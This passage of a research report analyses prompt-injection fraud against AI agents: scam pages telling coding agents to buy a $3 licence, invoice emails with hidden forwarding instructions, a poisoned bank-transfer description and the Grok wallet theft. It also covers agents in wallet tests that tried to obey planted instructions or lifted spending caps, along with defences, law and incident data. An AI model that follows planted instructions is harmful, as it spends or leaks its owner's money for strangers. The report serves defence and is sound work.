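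Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, told SC Media that the scammer may have chosen amounts of $1 to $5 to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits. Small payments require many victims, just as Michael Smith's low play counts required many songs. eSecurity Planet's *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* summarises Proofpoint research which found that criminals can rent prompt injection tools from about $150 a month. Fifty payments of $3 would cover that, but collecting $10,000 at $3 each would take 3,334 payments. If four in 26 visiting agents paid, as in Zscaler's trial, that would take visits from nearly 22,000 agents with access to money. This may be why the page also offered the licence to human visitors.

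### What Zscaler's trial measured

Zscaler built an agent that could browse and pay, gave it imaginary money and tested it with 26 language models. Four of them paid: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The first three were already more than a year old. The four make up 15 percent of the models tested, but their share of the agents in use may be different because some models are far more popular than others. Zscaler set no spending limit because it wanted to measure the worst case, but most limits would have allowed a $3 payment anyway.

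The second campaign copied DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, at a similar web address. Hidden text described the copy as the official site and instructed models to rank it first in their answers. The page didn't ask for payment, so its owner presumably wanted agents to send people there.

Zscaler asked the same 26 models which addresses were trustworthy. None accepted the copy of the DeBank site when they also had the real site to compare. Without the real site, only GPT-5.4 accepted the copy when given other web sources, and only Claude Sonnet 4.5 did when given just the fake page. Zscaler concludes that a trusted reference helps. This is plausible, but a difference of one model in each case is thin evidence for it.

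Zscaler identified no agent or person who lost money to either campaign. The scammer's wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the price on the page and may have come from earlier schemes. Zscaler describes its results as "measurable real-world impact", but the payments in those results took place in a sandbox, a sealed test environment. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), a machine-written entry in a public incident monitor, attributes financial losses to the campaigns. Zscaler's report contains no evidence of such losses, so both campaigns count as observed attempts.

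### Invoices with a message for the mail agent

Some companies let AI agents sort, summarise and forward their email. On 22 October 2026 Sublime Security, which sells email protection, detected an invoice fraud that also included instructions for such agents. The company's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* lists its report on the campaign under 26 October.

*Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) reports that the emails contained invoices for around $88,000 in the name of a North American security company. The sender posed as a founder or chief executive of the target company and usually wrote to its financial controller. Invented earlier messages made the request look familiar, and the emails offered a 10 percent discount that was about to expire.

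Most of this was ordinary fraud against people. Microsoft (2026) described a similar September campaign that used a fake chief executive and an invented email thread to demand almost $50,000. The October emails added a line in special characters that mail programs don't display but a language model may be able to read. The line was an instruction for the agent to forward the email and the attached invoice, unchanged, to what looked like an accounts-payable address at the target company.

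The scammer could have written to that address directly, but a forwarded invoice would arrive from the controller's own mailbox, and a colleague might take it as approved. Trent adds that it could also start an automated payment process.

When Sublime Security tested the email on several models, some never mentioned the hidden line, some included it in their summaries, and some recognised the attack and advised reporting it. Trent describes no case in which an agent forwarded the email or a company paid, so this too is known only as an attempt. Removing invisible characters before a model reads the email would have defeated this version.

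The campaign differed from what Sublime Security had seen before. In June, *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, 2026) reported that almost all the prompt injections the company was finding were meant to make security software classify an email as harmless. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that by early October another security company, Barracuda, had also found phishing emails written for both people and AI assistants.

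### A transfer of two cents

The digital bank bunq has more than 20 million customers and an AI assistant in its app that answers questions about their accounts. The security company Blue41 tested the assistant for the bank. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) explains how a transfer of €0.02 could turn the assistant against a customer.

The sender of a bank transfer can add a short description, and the testers put their instructions there. To trigger the attack, the customer only had to ask the assistant about recent transactions. The software then fetched the list, including the description, and passed it to the language model. The assistant showed the customer a phishing message disguised as a request to confirm their identity again. The message appeared inside the bank's own app and could mention the customer's real transactions.

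The bank already had filters against prompt injection. They caught a crude instruction with high confidence but missed one that Vissers and Van hamme wrote to resemble ordinary transaction data. The filters examined the transaction description on its own, where it looked harmless, but it became dangerous when the assistant combined it with the customer's question and account data.

At two cents each, transfers to 10,000 customers would cost €200. The attacker would also need the customers' account numbers and a bank account that doesn't reveal who opened it, such as one of the 47 that the Amsterdam man opened. Blue41 and the bank discussed fixes, including withholding descriptions that the assistant doesn't need, restricting links in its answers and watching for unusual behaviour. Blue41 then confirmed that the bank's changes stopped the attack. The test showed that the attack was possible,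 but didn't measure how often it would have worked on real customers.

### Acting on a stranger's words with the owner's authority

The agents in these cases were allowed to spend a programmer's money, send email from a controller's mailbox or publish messages in a bank's app, and they read text that anyone could write. A model cannot reliably separate its owner's instructions from other text, so a scammer or tester without those permissions can use the agent's by putting instructions in text it reads.

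The fault is older than language models. In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler, a program that translates code, which had permission to write in a protected folder. A user without that permission told the compiler to write some of its output to the company's billing file, and the compiler overwrote the file. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy. An ordinary access check doesn't help, because it tests whether the deputy has permission, which it does.

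On 4 May 2026, an attacker stole from the cryptocurrency wallet of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Bankr, a service that lets people trade cryptocurrency by posting messages, had created the wallet automatically. Nobody at xAI managed it, and Grok's account on the social network X controlled it, according to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*. The attacker first gave the wallet a digital collectible that reportedly unlocked its transfer functions, then sent Grok a coded message.

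CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reports that the message was in Morse code, though CryptoSlate could not examine the original because somebody had deleted it. Grok translated the message in a public reply that tagged Bankr's bot. The bot treated the reply as a payment order and sent the attacker 3 billion tokens of the cryptocurrency DRB. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) values the tokens at $150,000 to $200,000, and press reports in the public AI Incident Database give figures in the same range. Bankr's founder said that about 80 percent of the money had been returned and the rest was in dispute. The disputed part would be worth about $30,000 at the lower valuation.

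Bankr confirmed the loss, so this case is stronger evidence than an observed attempt, though weaker than a conviction. Unlike in the Zscaler campaigns, the attacker wrote to Grok openly instead of planting text for it to find. Grok only translated a message, which was harmless in itself. The serious mistake was letting any public post by Grok move money. A chatbot that was harder to trick would have reduced that risk but not removed it.

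Confirmed thefts of this kind are rare. Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email* (May 2026) reported only a handful of documented victims of prompt injection. Researchers have found many more ways to attack agents than criminals are known to have used. Constantin's *AI agent security* (2026) covers four attacks that research teams published within ten days in July. Their targets included the browser agent Claude for Chrome and an agent's stored memory.

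### Why permissions matter as much as the model

The average loss from one planted instruction is roughly

(chance that the model follows it) × (chance that no other check stops it) × (amount the agent can pay)

Suppose one company's agent follows planted instructions 15 percent of the time but can spend no more than $5. Another company's agent follows them only 1 percent of the time but can spend up to $100,000. With no other checks, each planted instruction costs the first company at most 75 cents on average and the second at most $1,000, even though the second company's agent is less likely to follow it.

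The bunq assistant could mislead a customer by displaying a message. Vissers and Van hamme point out that the same weakness becomes more dangerous as an assistant gains access to tools and account operations. An agent can also lose a large sum without any hidden instruction. *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, an audit of agent incidents from November 2026, cites the case of Lobstar Wilde, an agent that accidentally sent $442,000 to a stranger begging online.

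A payment can therefore fail because the model refuses to request it or because separate software blocks it. *APort Vault* (2026) notes that almost all published measurements concern the model.

### How current models behave with a wallet

*Proof-Gated Signing* (October 2026) tested both points on agents that operated a cryptocurrency wallet. Claude Opus 5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku each performed ten tasks, six of which contained planted instructions or false information.

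| Planted content | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice with the attacker's address | ignored | ignored |
| Advertisement for a fake trading pool | ignored | ignored |
| Demand for a "fee" in a price quote | did not pay | abandoned the task |
| Free tokens that would empty the wallet | declined | tried to comply, blocked |
| Forum post asking for transfer of ownership | declined | tried to comply, blocked |
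| Fake bridge in the documentation | proposed payment, blocked | proposed payment, blocked |

The models resisted in eight of the 12 cases. The evidence for two of the other four is Haiku's own report that it tried to follow the instructions but a safety filter in the surrounding software stopped it. The sample is small, and the researchers had told the agents that this was a test environment, which may have made the agents more careful.

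Both models failed on the bridge, a service that moves cryptocurrency from one network to another. One plausible reason is that an agent needs an address to send the money to when it uses a bridge, and the documentation supplied one. The agent could make the mistake without disobeying its owner. False statements also worked better than commands in the phishing tests described earlier, and the $3 licence was another false statement about how to finish a task.

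### Lists of approved recipients

An allowlist, a fixed list of recipients that the wallet may pay, stopped the payment to the fake bridge. The study's own system, which checks each transaction against formal rules before signing it, also blocked the payment. A second language model, acting as a judge, approved an equivalent payment in both versions tested. Without an independent record of the real bridge's address, a judge is little better able than the agent to recognize the fake.

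*NOMOS* (2026) describes a more flexible rule for a simulated bank. The software allows a payment only if the user named the recipient or the recipient appears in the account's transaction history. In one example, a user asked an agent to pay a bill that contained a hidden instruction to send money elsewhere. The agent followed the instruction, but the software blocked the payment. Persuasive text can't change the decision because the software doesn't interpret it when applying the rule.

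However, an attacker who sends the victim two cents also appears in the transaction history, so a bank should count only recipients that the customer has paid before. It should also apply the rule to payments of zero, because in another *NOMOS* example the agent prepared a $0 transfer whose subject line contained the user's scheduled payments. No spending limit would stop such a transfer, even though the information might be worth more to a criminal than a small payment.

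An allowlist suits a company that pays the same 50 suppliers every month, but it hinders a shopping agent whose purpose is to find new sellers. The owner of such an agent needs another way to decide which sellers to trust, such as relying on a marketplace that has checked them.

### Spending limits and confirmation

A spending limit reduces the worst loss but doesn't prevent small thefts, because a scammer can keep each payment below the limit. If a company runs 1,000 agents with a limit of $5 per payment, and each agent is tricked into buying one $3 licence a day, the company loses $3,000 a day. It also needs a limit on total spending and someone to notice when hundreds of agents pay the same new recipient. As with Smith's streaming accounts, the pattern is much easier to find across accounts than within one.

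The spending limit also has to be one the agent can't change. In a test by researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale, nine of ten leading models lifted a user's spending cap when they could read the one-time passwords in the user's email, according to PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026). A confirmation code adds little protection if the agent can both read and enter it.

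Confirmation works better on a separate device that the agent can't operate, where the bank, instead of the agent, supplies the recipient and amount. Requests should also be rare enough that people read them. If an agent makes 200 payments a month and ten go to new recipients, asking only about those ten saves the owner's attention for the riskier payments.

The owner can still approve a fraudulent payment. The fake documentation page was also set up to sell its licence to humans, and the October invoices mainly targeted the financial controller. For large payments, Trent recommends calling the supplier back before releasing money or changing bank details. The caller should use a number from the company's own records, because a scammer can print a false one on the invoice. Nobody will make that call for a $3 licence, so the company depends on its spending limits for such small payments.

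### Separating reading from acting

Developers can also split the work between two programs. One model reads incoming emails but has no tools, and fills in a form with the invoice number, the amount and the account to be paid. A second program, which can start payments, receives only the form. The instruction in the October emails would have failed with this design, because the form has no field for a forwarding address and the model that reads the emails cannot send anything.

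The reader can still copy a false account number into the form, so the second program has to compare it with the supplier's stored details. Separation therefore works best with a list of approved recipients. Separation also makes an assistant somewhat less useful. The bunq assistant can add up a month's spending without the descriptions of incoming transfers, but it needs them if a customer asks what a payment was for.

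Separation is hardest for coding agents, the targets of the first campaign Zscaler described. They read a stranger's documentation in order to follow it, and genuine documentation often includes a step for obtaining a key. An owner can avoid the problem by giving the agent no means of payment and buying any licence personally. That takes a few minutes if the agent needs one key a month, but it would defeat the purpose of an agent whose job is to buy things.

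## What the law says about deceiving a machine

A coding agent can lose its owner $3 by buying a worthless licence from a scam page, without any person reading the page. Lawyers have traditionally thought of fraud as deceiving a person, so it isn't obvious that tricking software counts. Courts faced this question in financial markets before language models could pay for anything, because programs were already trading with strangers in fractions of a second. Two men in Norway who profited from one such program's mistakes went free, while a man in the United States who misled several firms' programs went to prison.

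### A program that raised its prices after every sale

In late 2007 two Norwegian day traders who did not know each other found the same flaw in a program that traded on the Oslo stock exchange. The program belonged to Timber Hill, a unit of the American company Interactive Brokers, according to Finextra's *Norwegian court acquits day traders in algo cracking case*. It offered to buy and sell the same shares all day and earned the difference between its two prices. After each sale it raised both prices, no matter how few shares it had sold.

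The Supreme Court's judgment, Norges Høyesterett's *HR-2012-00919-A* (2012), describes how the traders used this. They bought a large block of shares at the normal price, bought small lots to push the program's prices up, and then sold everything back to it. In the invented example below, the program offers to trade up to 1,000 shares at a time and moves its prices by one krone after each trade.

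| Program buys at / sells at | Trader's next step | Trader's cash, in kroner |
|---|---|---|
| 99 / 101 | buys 1,000 shares | −101,000 |
| 100 / 102 | buys 10 | −1,020 |
| 101 / 103 | buys 10 | −1,030 |
| 102 / 104 | buys 10 | −1,040 |
| 103 / 105 | buys 10 | −1,050 |
| 104 / 106 | buys 10 | −1,060 |
| 105 / 107 | sells 1,000 | +105,000 |
| 104 / 106 | sells 50 | +5,200 |

The trader makes 4,000 kroner, all of it from the 1,000 shares bought at 101 and sold at 105. If the program had moved its prices in proportion to the number of shares sold, the five small purchases would have raised them by 0.05 kroner instead of 5, and the trader would have lost money.

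The method worked only with shares that few other people were trading, and it usually took only a few minutes. One man used it 42 times and the other 30, and together they made almost 400,000 kroner before fees, or about 5,500 kroner each time. The exchange's surveillance system raised several alarms, and on 14 March 2008 the exchange halted trading in one of the shares.

Oslo District Court convicted both men of market manipulation in October 2010 and gave them suspended sentences of 120 and 90 days. The Court of Appeal acquitted them a year later, and in May 2012 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals by three votes to two.

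All five judges agreed that the trades met the law's definition of manipulation. The small purchases gave a misleading signal because the traders wanted to move the price, not to own more shares, and the resulting price was artificial even though it lasted only minutes. The majority still acquitted the traders under a general principle of Norwegian criminal law, which exempts conduct that a law's wording covers but lawmakers did not intend it to cover.

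Judge Webster, who wrote the leading opinion, gave weight to experts who said the market accepted such trading. The men had also acted openly, traded on a small scale and prompted Timber Hill to stop its irrational pricing. She added that a company may reasonably choose an imperfect program and accept some losses to people who work out its pattern, because a better program could cost more than it saves. She reached her conclusion with some doubt, and two parts of her reasoning are hard to reconcile. She found that the signal was misleading and wrote that the activity could have made other traders believe there was real interest in the shares, but in acquitting the men she accepted the experts' view that other traders had received no misleading signal.

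Judge Tønder, dissenting, rejected the comparison with outwitting a bad human trader. A person who lost money on every such trade would soon stop, but the program repeated the same mistake for months because nobody responsible for it noticed. He also thought the men should have reported the flaw to the financial regulator instead of exploiting it until they were caught.

A month after the judgment, the prosecutor, Knudsen (2012), asked in a talk titled *Robotsaken* whether people were now free to manipulate the market if the other party was a robot. The judgment doesn't go that far, since the majority relied on the facts of the case. Knudsen also pointed to a coming EU regulation on market abuse, which Norway adopted in 2021. The regulation expressly covers misleading orders placed by electronic means, so the 2012 judgment is a limited guide to how a court would decide today.

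### Orders that Coscia meant to cancel

Michael Coscia, an American futures trader, commissioned two programs in 2011 for a tactic called spoofing. The programs placed a small order that he wanted filled and much larger orders on the other side of the market that he meant to cancel. Congress had banned spoofing in 2010, and Cleary Gottlieb (2017), a law firm, notes that Coscia was the first trader convicted under the ban.

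The appeal ruling in *USA v. Michael Coscia* (Ripple, 2017) describes one round of trading in copper futures, which are contracts to buy or sell copper later at an agreed price. Coscia offered to sell five contracts at $3.2755 a pound, slightly above the market price. He then placed large orders to buy at $3.2740, $3.2745 and $3.2750. These orders made demand appear to be rising, and his five contracts sold at the price he wanted.

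He then did the reverse, offering to buy five contracts at $3.2750 while placing orders to sell 184 contracts at $3.2770 and $3.2765. The large orders made supply look plentiful, his small order filled, and his program cancelled the large ones. The whole round took about two-thirds of a second.

Each contract covers 25,000 pounds of copper, so a gain of $0.0005 a pound on five contracts comes to $62.50. Coscia made $1.4 million in about ten weeks, which would take 22,400 rounds of this size. That fits Ripple's statement that Coscia repeated the process tens of thousands of times.

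Coscia argued that his orders were real, because anyone could have accepted them while they were open, and that high-speed traders cancel 98 percent of their orders anyway. The court replied that the crime is placing an order while intending to cancel it. An honest trader may use an order that cancels itself if nobody accepts it immediately, but still hopes that somebody will. Coscia's programs cancelled the large orders after a few milliseconds, as soon as anyone began to accept them, or once the small order had filled. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, 35.61 percent of his small orders were filled but only 0.08 percent of his large ones.

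A jury convicted Coscia of spoofing and commodities fraud in 2015. The judge sentenced him to three years in prison, and the appeal court upheld the verdict in 2017. Traders had complained that the ban on spoofing could cover legitimate trading, according to Davis Polk's *Spoofing Rule Governing Commodities Trading Survives Constitutional Vagueness Challenge*. Prosecutors must prove intent, which reduces that risk but is usually hard to do. In this case much of the evidence of intent came from the programs, whose designer testified that Coscia had wanted them to act "like a decoy".

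### True and false inputs

The Norwegian traders paid for every share and sometimes lost money. Timber Hill's program was correctly informed that it had just sold ten shares, and made a poor inference from it. Coscia's large orders falsely indicated to other traders that he was willing to buy or sell at certain prices. The clearest difference between exploiting a predictable system and deceiving it is therefore whether the input is false. By this test, most of the attacks described earlier are deception, including Michael Smith's use of invented listeners, to which he pleaded guilty.

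The distinction has limits, because all five Norwegian judges thought that even a genuine purchase can mislead if the buyer only wants to move the price. The same difficulty arose in the American case of Avraham Eisenberg, who used his own trades to drive up the price of a cryptocurrency token in October 2022. He then borrowed about $110 million from Mango Markets, a trading and lending service run by software, against his inflated holdings. A jury convicted him in 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge in New York acquitted him of wire fraud because prosecutors had not proved that he made a false statement to the service. The judge set aside the other convictions because the trial had taken place in the wrong district.

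Timber Hill's program followed a rule written by a programmer, and most of the programs that Coscia misled probably did too. *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang and Wellman, 2017) tested whether traders that learn from data have similar weaknesses. In its simulated market, some traders ignored other people's open orders and others used them to predict prices. Learning from the orders was useful when nobody was spoofing, but it also let a spoofer push the price in the desired direction. When traders could change strategy in response, fewer of them relied on the orders, though in most versions of the market some still did.

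Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, calculated which orders to add so that a learned model would misjudge the market, and kept the orders small to limit the cost. Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues (2020), in *Taking Over the Stock Market*, prepared in advance a single pattern of small changes to market data that misled three trading algorithms, even when the attacker could not see the model. These were tests, and a real attacker would also have to place the orders quickly enough and keep other traders from accepting them.

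One of Webster's arguments would be weaker for a trading program that had learned from data. She reasoned that a company might knowingly accept the cost of a simple rule. But nobody chooses the particular errors that a model picks up in training. The company still chooses to let the model trade, and it can limit how much the model may lose.

### Fraud without a deceived person

English law dealt with the deception of machines by changing the definition of fraud. Under *Fraud Act 2006, Section 2*, which applies in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, a person commits fraud by dishonestly making a false representation to gain something or to expose someone else to a loss. Under subsection 5, a person can make a representation by submitting it to a system or device, with or without human involvement.

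The *Fraud Act 2006 Explanatory Notes* give typing a number into a chip-and-PIN machine as an example of making a representation to a machine. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, had found it unclear whether this was legally possible but considered a special provision unnecessary, and Parliament added one anyway. The notes also explain that a person who misuses a credit card commits fraud even if the shop is not deceived and nobody gains or loses anything.

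Many attacks that this report grades only as observed attempts could therefore be completed crimes in England. The page for military glasses included a false statement, aimed at an automated reviewer, that a compliance team had cleared the advertisement. If English law applied to the page and the scammer made that statement dishonestly for profit, it would be fraud even if it didn't affect any model's decision.

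An offender who sincerely thinks it is acceptable to deceive robots would not escape liability on that ground. The notes describe an older test, under which defendants also had to realise that ordinary people would consider their conduct dishonest. The UK Supreme Court rejected that requirement in 2017, in *Ivey v Genting Casinos*. The gambler in that case had persuaded a croupier to turn certain cards so that he could recognise them by their backs, and he did not think this was cheating.

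In 1986 Germany added an offence of computer fraud alongside its traditional offence of fraud, which requires that a person be deceived. The new offence covers anyone who causes a loss by influencing the result of data processing, whether by using false data, using data without permission or interfering in some other unauthorised way. The Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime, requires its members to have a similar offence.

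Norway also has a computer fraud offence. The Supreme Court of Norway's *Summaries* include a December 2012 judgment that set a sentence of one year and ten months for helping to break into an internet bank and drain its customers' accounts. Seven months earlier, the same court had acquitted the day traders. Prosecutors had charged them with market manipulation, so the court did not decide whether the computer fraud offence could also cover their trades.

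American law has no general counterpart to subsection 5, but Coscia's conviction shows that a fraud charge can succeed without one. The court in effect treated misleading a firm's program as misleading the firm. The charge required a scheme to defraud a person, and the jury had to find that the scheme could influence the decision of the person it was addressed to. No human could have read and weighed Coscia's orders in two-thirds of a second. Witnesses testified that the orders had tricked their firms' algorithms, and one firm had lost $480 in 400 milliseconds.

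### Who is liable when an agent pays

The table gives the likely results of applying these laws to the fake documentation page that told coding agents to buy a licence for $3, assuming prosecutors can prove who wrote the page and that the writer was dishonest.

| Law | Main requirement | If an agent paid | If every agent refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| England: fraud by false representation | A dishonest false statement, made for gain or to cause loss | Fraud | Still fraud |
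| Germany: computer fraud | A loss caused by improperly influencing data processing | Computer fraud | Attempt |
| United States: wire fraud | A scheme to obtain money through false statements, using electronic communications | Wire fraud | Still wire fraud |

The licence page is an easy case because it contained the false statement that the licence would fix the programmer's error. A bare command such as "forward this invoice" is neither true nor false. An English prosecutor could argue that the writer falsely implied having the agent owner's authority, as a thief who presents a stolen card implies having permission to use it. The German offence fits a bare command more easily because it also covers unauthorised interference without a false statement.

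The theft from Grok's wallet would be harder to prosecute as fraud. The attacker asked Grok to translate a coded message, Grok did so, and Bankr's bot was built to act on Grok's posts. The attacker could argue, as Eisenberg did, that the software had worked as designed. A prosecutor would reply that nobody at xAI or Bankr had agreed to give the money away. That argument is strong under a law against unauthorised interference but weaker under one that requires a lie.

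The agent can't commit a crime, and an owner who did not know about the planted instruction has no dishonest intent. But if the thief has disappeared, someone else has to bear the loss. EU payment law generally requires a bank to refund payments the customer did not authorise, unless the customer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. The owner could argue that they authorised the agent to buy what it needed, not to pay a swindler. The bank could answer that the owner had given the agent the means to pay and that the order was correctly authenticated. The rules were written for customers who approve their own payments, and they don't clearly settle this dispute.

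The owner could also make a claim against the agent's developer, but the contract may limit the developer's liability. A new EU directive extends strict product liability to software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injuries, damaged property and lost private data, but not money an agent has paid to the wrong person.

If the agent bought something from an honest seller, the owner might want to cancel the purchase as a mistake. Singapore's Court of Appeal considered a similar problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), after a platform's error led programs to exchange cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. Because the programs could only follow their instructions, the court asked what their programmer knew when writing them. It found that the programmer had not known of any mistake and held that the platform was wrong to reverse the trades. That approach works poorly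 for a language model, because no programmer wrote a rule that explains its purchase.

### What the EU AI Act requires of developers

Laws that punish attackers do little good when the attackers can't be found, so lawmakers can also require developers to make their systems harder to attack. Article 15 of the EU's 2024 AI Act does this for systems the act classifies as high-risk. Developers must protect these systems against outsiders who try to change their use, output or performance. Where appropriate, the protection must include measures against poisoned training data and inputs designed to make the model err. Hidden instructions to a language model would probably count as such inputs.

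The article sets no maximum success rate for attacks. Technical standards were meant to supply the details, but they are late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives this delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. National Law Review reports that the rules for uses such as recruitment and credit assessment were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

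Most systems in use before those dates will be exempt until their design changes significantly. Many models are retrained every few weeks, so it could matter a great deal whether routine retraining counts as such a change. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

Annex III of the act lists the high-risk uses, and most of the systems that criminals attack in this report fall outside it.

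| System | Treatment under Annex III |
|---|---|
| Comparing a selfie with an identity document | Excluded from the entry on biometric identification |
| Detecting payment fraud | Excluded from the entry on creditworthiness |
| Assessing a person's creditworthiness | High-risk |
| Screening job applications | High-risk |
| Filtering spam or malware, reviewing advertisements, detecting fake music plays | Not listed |

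The exclusion for identity checks covers systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be. The 2026 regulation did not amend Annex III, but it added a list of codes for the bodies that will assess high-risk systems. The biometric section of that list covers remote identification, categorisation and emotion recognition, but not identity verification.

Both exclusions are narrower than they may seem. The one for fraud detection applies only to the act's creditworthiness entry. Software that a public authority uses to decide whether someone should lose a welfare benefit could still be high-risk under another entry, even if its purpose is to detect fraud.

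### Other rules for banks and software companies

Banks have security duties under other laws. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to manage the risks of their computer systems, test those systems and report serious incidents. EU payment rules require banks to monitor transactions for fraud, taking into account the amount, known fraud methods and signs of malware. Anti-money-laundering law also requires banks to identify their customers.

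The European Banking Authority's guidelines on opening accounts remotely come closest to addressing the attacks on face checks. Under these guidelines, which have applied since October 2023, banks that verify customers without a live employee should check that the person is really present and use reliable face-comparison software. The guidelines were already in place when the man convicted in Amsterdam opened his accounts, so they do not guarantee that a bank's checks are effective.

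Outside finance, the NIS2 directive sets security duties for cloud services, online marketplaces and other important companies. The Cyber Resilience Act covers software sold in the EU and puts antivirus programs in an "important" category that faces stricter assessment. Its main duties start in December 2027. Data-protection law requires companies to secure the personal data they process. These laws deal with security in general, and a company could follow them without testing whether a learned model resists inputs designed to mislead it.

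### Whether the exclusions make sense

The act classifies uses mainly by their danger to people's health, safety and rights. Its preamble justifies excluding identity verification on the grounds that this affects people's rights much less than systems that can identify many people without their active involvement. A customer who takes a selfie to open an account knows about the check and can usually ask for another method.

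Banks also have a financial reason to stop payment fraud, because they must refund many of the losses. Extra paperwork could slow the retraining that keeps their detectors up to date. High-risk classification would bring other duties and give affected people a right to have certain decisions explained. An explanation would help an honest customer whose payment was refused, but it would also help a thief work out what to change next time.

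The argument about incentives is weaker for identity checks, because most of the harm from the Amsterdam accounts fell on people other than the bank. A bank that considers only its own losses will spend too little on preventing such harm. Wrongly refusing applicants also affects their rights, since someone who can't open an account may be unable to receive a salary or pay rent.

General security rules may also miss weaknesses that only appear under attack, as with the two card-fraud detectors that performed alike until a simulated thief learned to evade them. Oddly, from December 2027 the AI Act will require new software that screens job applications to resist hidden text, but it will set no such requirement for software that decides whether to stop a €15,000 transfer.

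Lawmakers could apply Article 15 to identity checks and fraud detectors without imposing the other duties for high-risk systems. That would require testing against deliberate attacks but would not give thieves a right to an explanation. Financial supervisors could do something similar by including learned models in the simulated attacks that DORA already requires of the most important financial firms. But those exercises normally happen only once every three years, and a bank may retrain its fraud detector dozens of times in between.

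## How often criminals attack learned systems

Nobody publishes a count of criminal attacks on learned systems, although one would help a bank decide how much to spend on testing its models against them. Police and banks usually classify a fraud by its method, such as phishing or a stolen card, and often can't tell whether the offender set out to mislead a learned system. The available evidence comes from collections of incidents, one detailed study of phishing pages, police assessments and company surveys.

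### What MITRE's collection contains

The best-known collection, MITRE's ATLAS, includes the Shanghai invoice case. EC-Council's *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* (2026) counted 57 case studies in August 2026 and called them "real-world", but many are demonstrations by researchers. MITRE (2026) labels each case study either an incident or an exercise. Of entries 42 to 54, which it added between December 2025 and March 2026, five are incidents and eight are exercises.

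| Incident in 2025 | What the attacker did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SesameOp | Sent commands to spying software through OpenAI's service | Access to the victim's system for months |
| Skynet | Put an instruction to AI malware detectors in a malicious program | No effect on the models tested |
| LAMEHUG | Had a language model write commands for malware | Used against Ukraine's security and defence sector |
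| Amazon Q | Planted code telling an AI agent to delete files | Failed because of a programming error |
| Postmark | Published a fake email tool for AI agents | Users' emails copied to the attacker |

Only Skynet's author tried to make a learned detector misjudge a file. The SesameOp and LAMEHUG attackers used AI as a tool, and the fake Postmark tool worked without misleading any model. The Amazon Q attacker wrote instructions for an agent, but got them into the product through an access token with too many permissions, a conventional security failure.

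If five in 13 were typical, ATLAS would contain about 22 such incidents, collected over six years. The proportion may differ among the older entries, from before agents were common.

ATLAS grows when people submit cases and MITRE accepts them. This favours security companies, which gain publicity from a successful demonstration. Trend Micro, for example, advertised its accepted entry as a rare achievement because MITRE had accepted only 31 since 2020. A bank that reports a loss gets no such benefit, although MITRE (2023) offers protected or anonymous reporting. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) lists five banks among the 16 organisations that contributed to a recent expansion, but none of the 13 entries describes an attack on a bank.

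The number of entries is also a poor measure of change. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) gives a total of 33 for October 2025. The total rose to 57 ten months later, partly because MITRE had made submission easier and begun monthly releases. One test from October 2024 entered the collection only in January 2026. Four of the eight exercises were attacks on the same personal assistant, OpenClaw, all from the same ten days.

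MITRE also grades the techniques in the catalogue. "Feasible" means a technique worked in research, "demonstrated" that it worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and "realized" that an attacker used it in a real incident. The highest grade doesn't mean the attacker made any money. The sums MITRE gives can also mislead, as in the Shanghai case.

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examined supposedly real-world cases, mostly from ATLAS, for reasons to doubt the risk. In some, a realistic attacker would have achieved nothing useful. In others, ordinary security measures would have prevented most of the danger. In still others, academics had carried out the attack, and it was unclear who else would want to.

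Other collections are no larger. *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (2024), by Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, combines published reports with cases they gathered themselves, for a total of 32 security incidents. Many of these resulted from neglecting ordinary security practices. The public incident monitors mentioned earlier contain far more entries, but they rely heavily on press reports and cover many kinds of harm besides attacks.

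### Phishing pages with altered logos

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known argument that criminals rarely use advanced methods. A gradient measures how a model's output responds to each input number, and researchers use it to calculate adversarial examples. The paper, by academics and company researchers, notes that practitioners remained sceptical even though thousands of studies had shown models to be vulnerable.

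Its main evidence about criminals is the 100 phishing pages mentioned earlier, drawn from cases that a commercial detector had marked as uncertain. Part of that detector compares a page's appearance with the websites of well-known brands. If a page looks like a bank's but has a different address, it is probably phishing. An attacker can defeat this comparison by changing the logo enough that the software no longer recognises the brand but a visitor still does. PromptRiskDB's *Attempted Evasion of ML Phishing Webpage Detection System*, which reproduces the ATLAS entry on the case, lists the methods.

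| Method | Pages |
|---|---|
| Changing the style of the company name | 25 |
| Blurring the logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| Leaving out the company name | 16 |
| Leaving out the logo | 13 |
| Using a different logo | 12 |
| Stretching the logo | 11 |
| Using several forms or images | 10 |
| Adding background patterns | 8 |
| Disguising the login form | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

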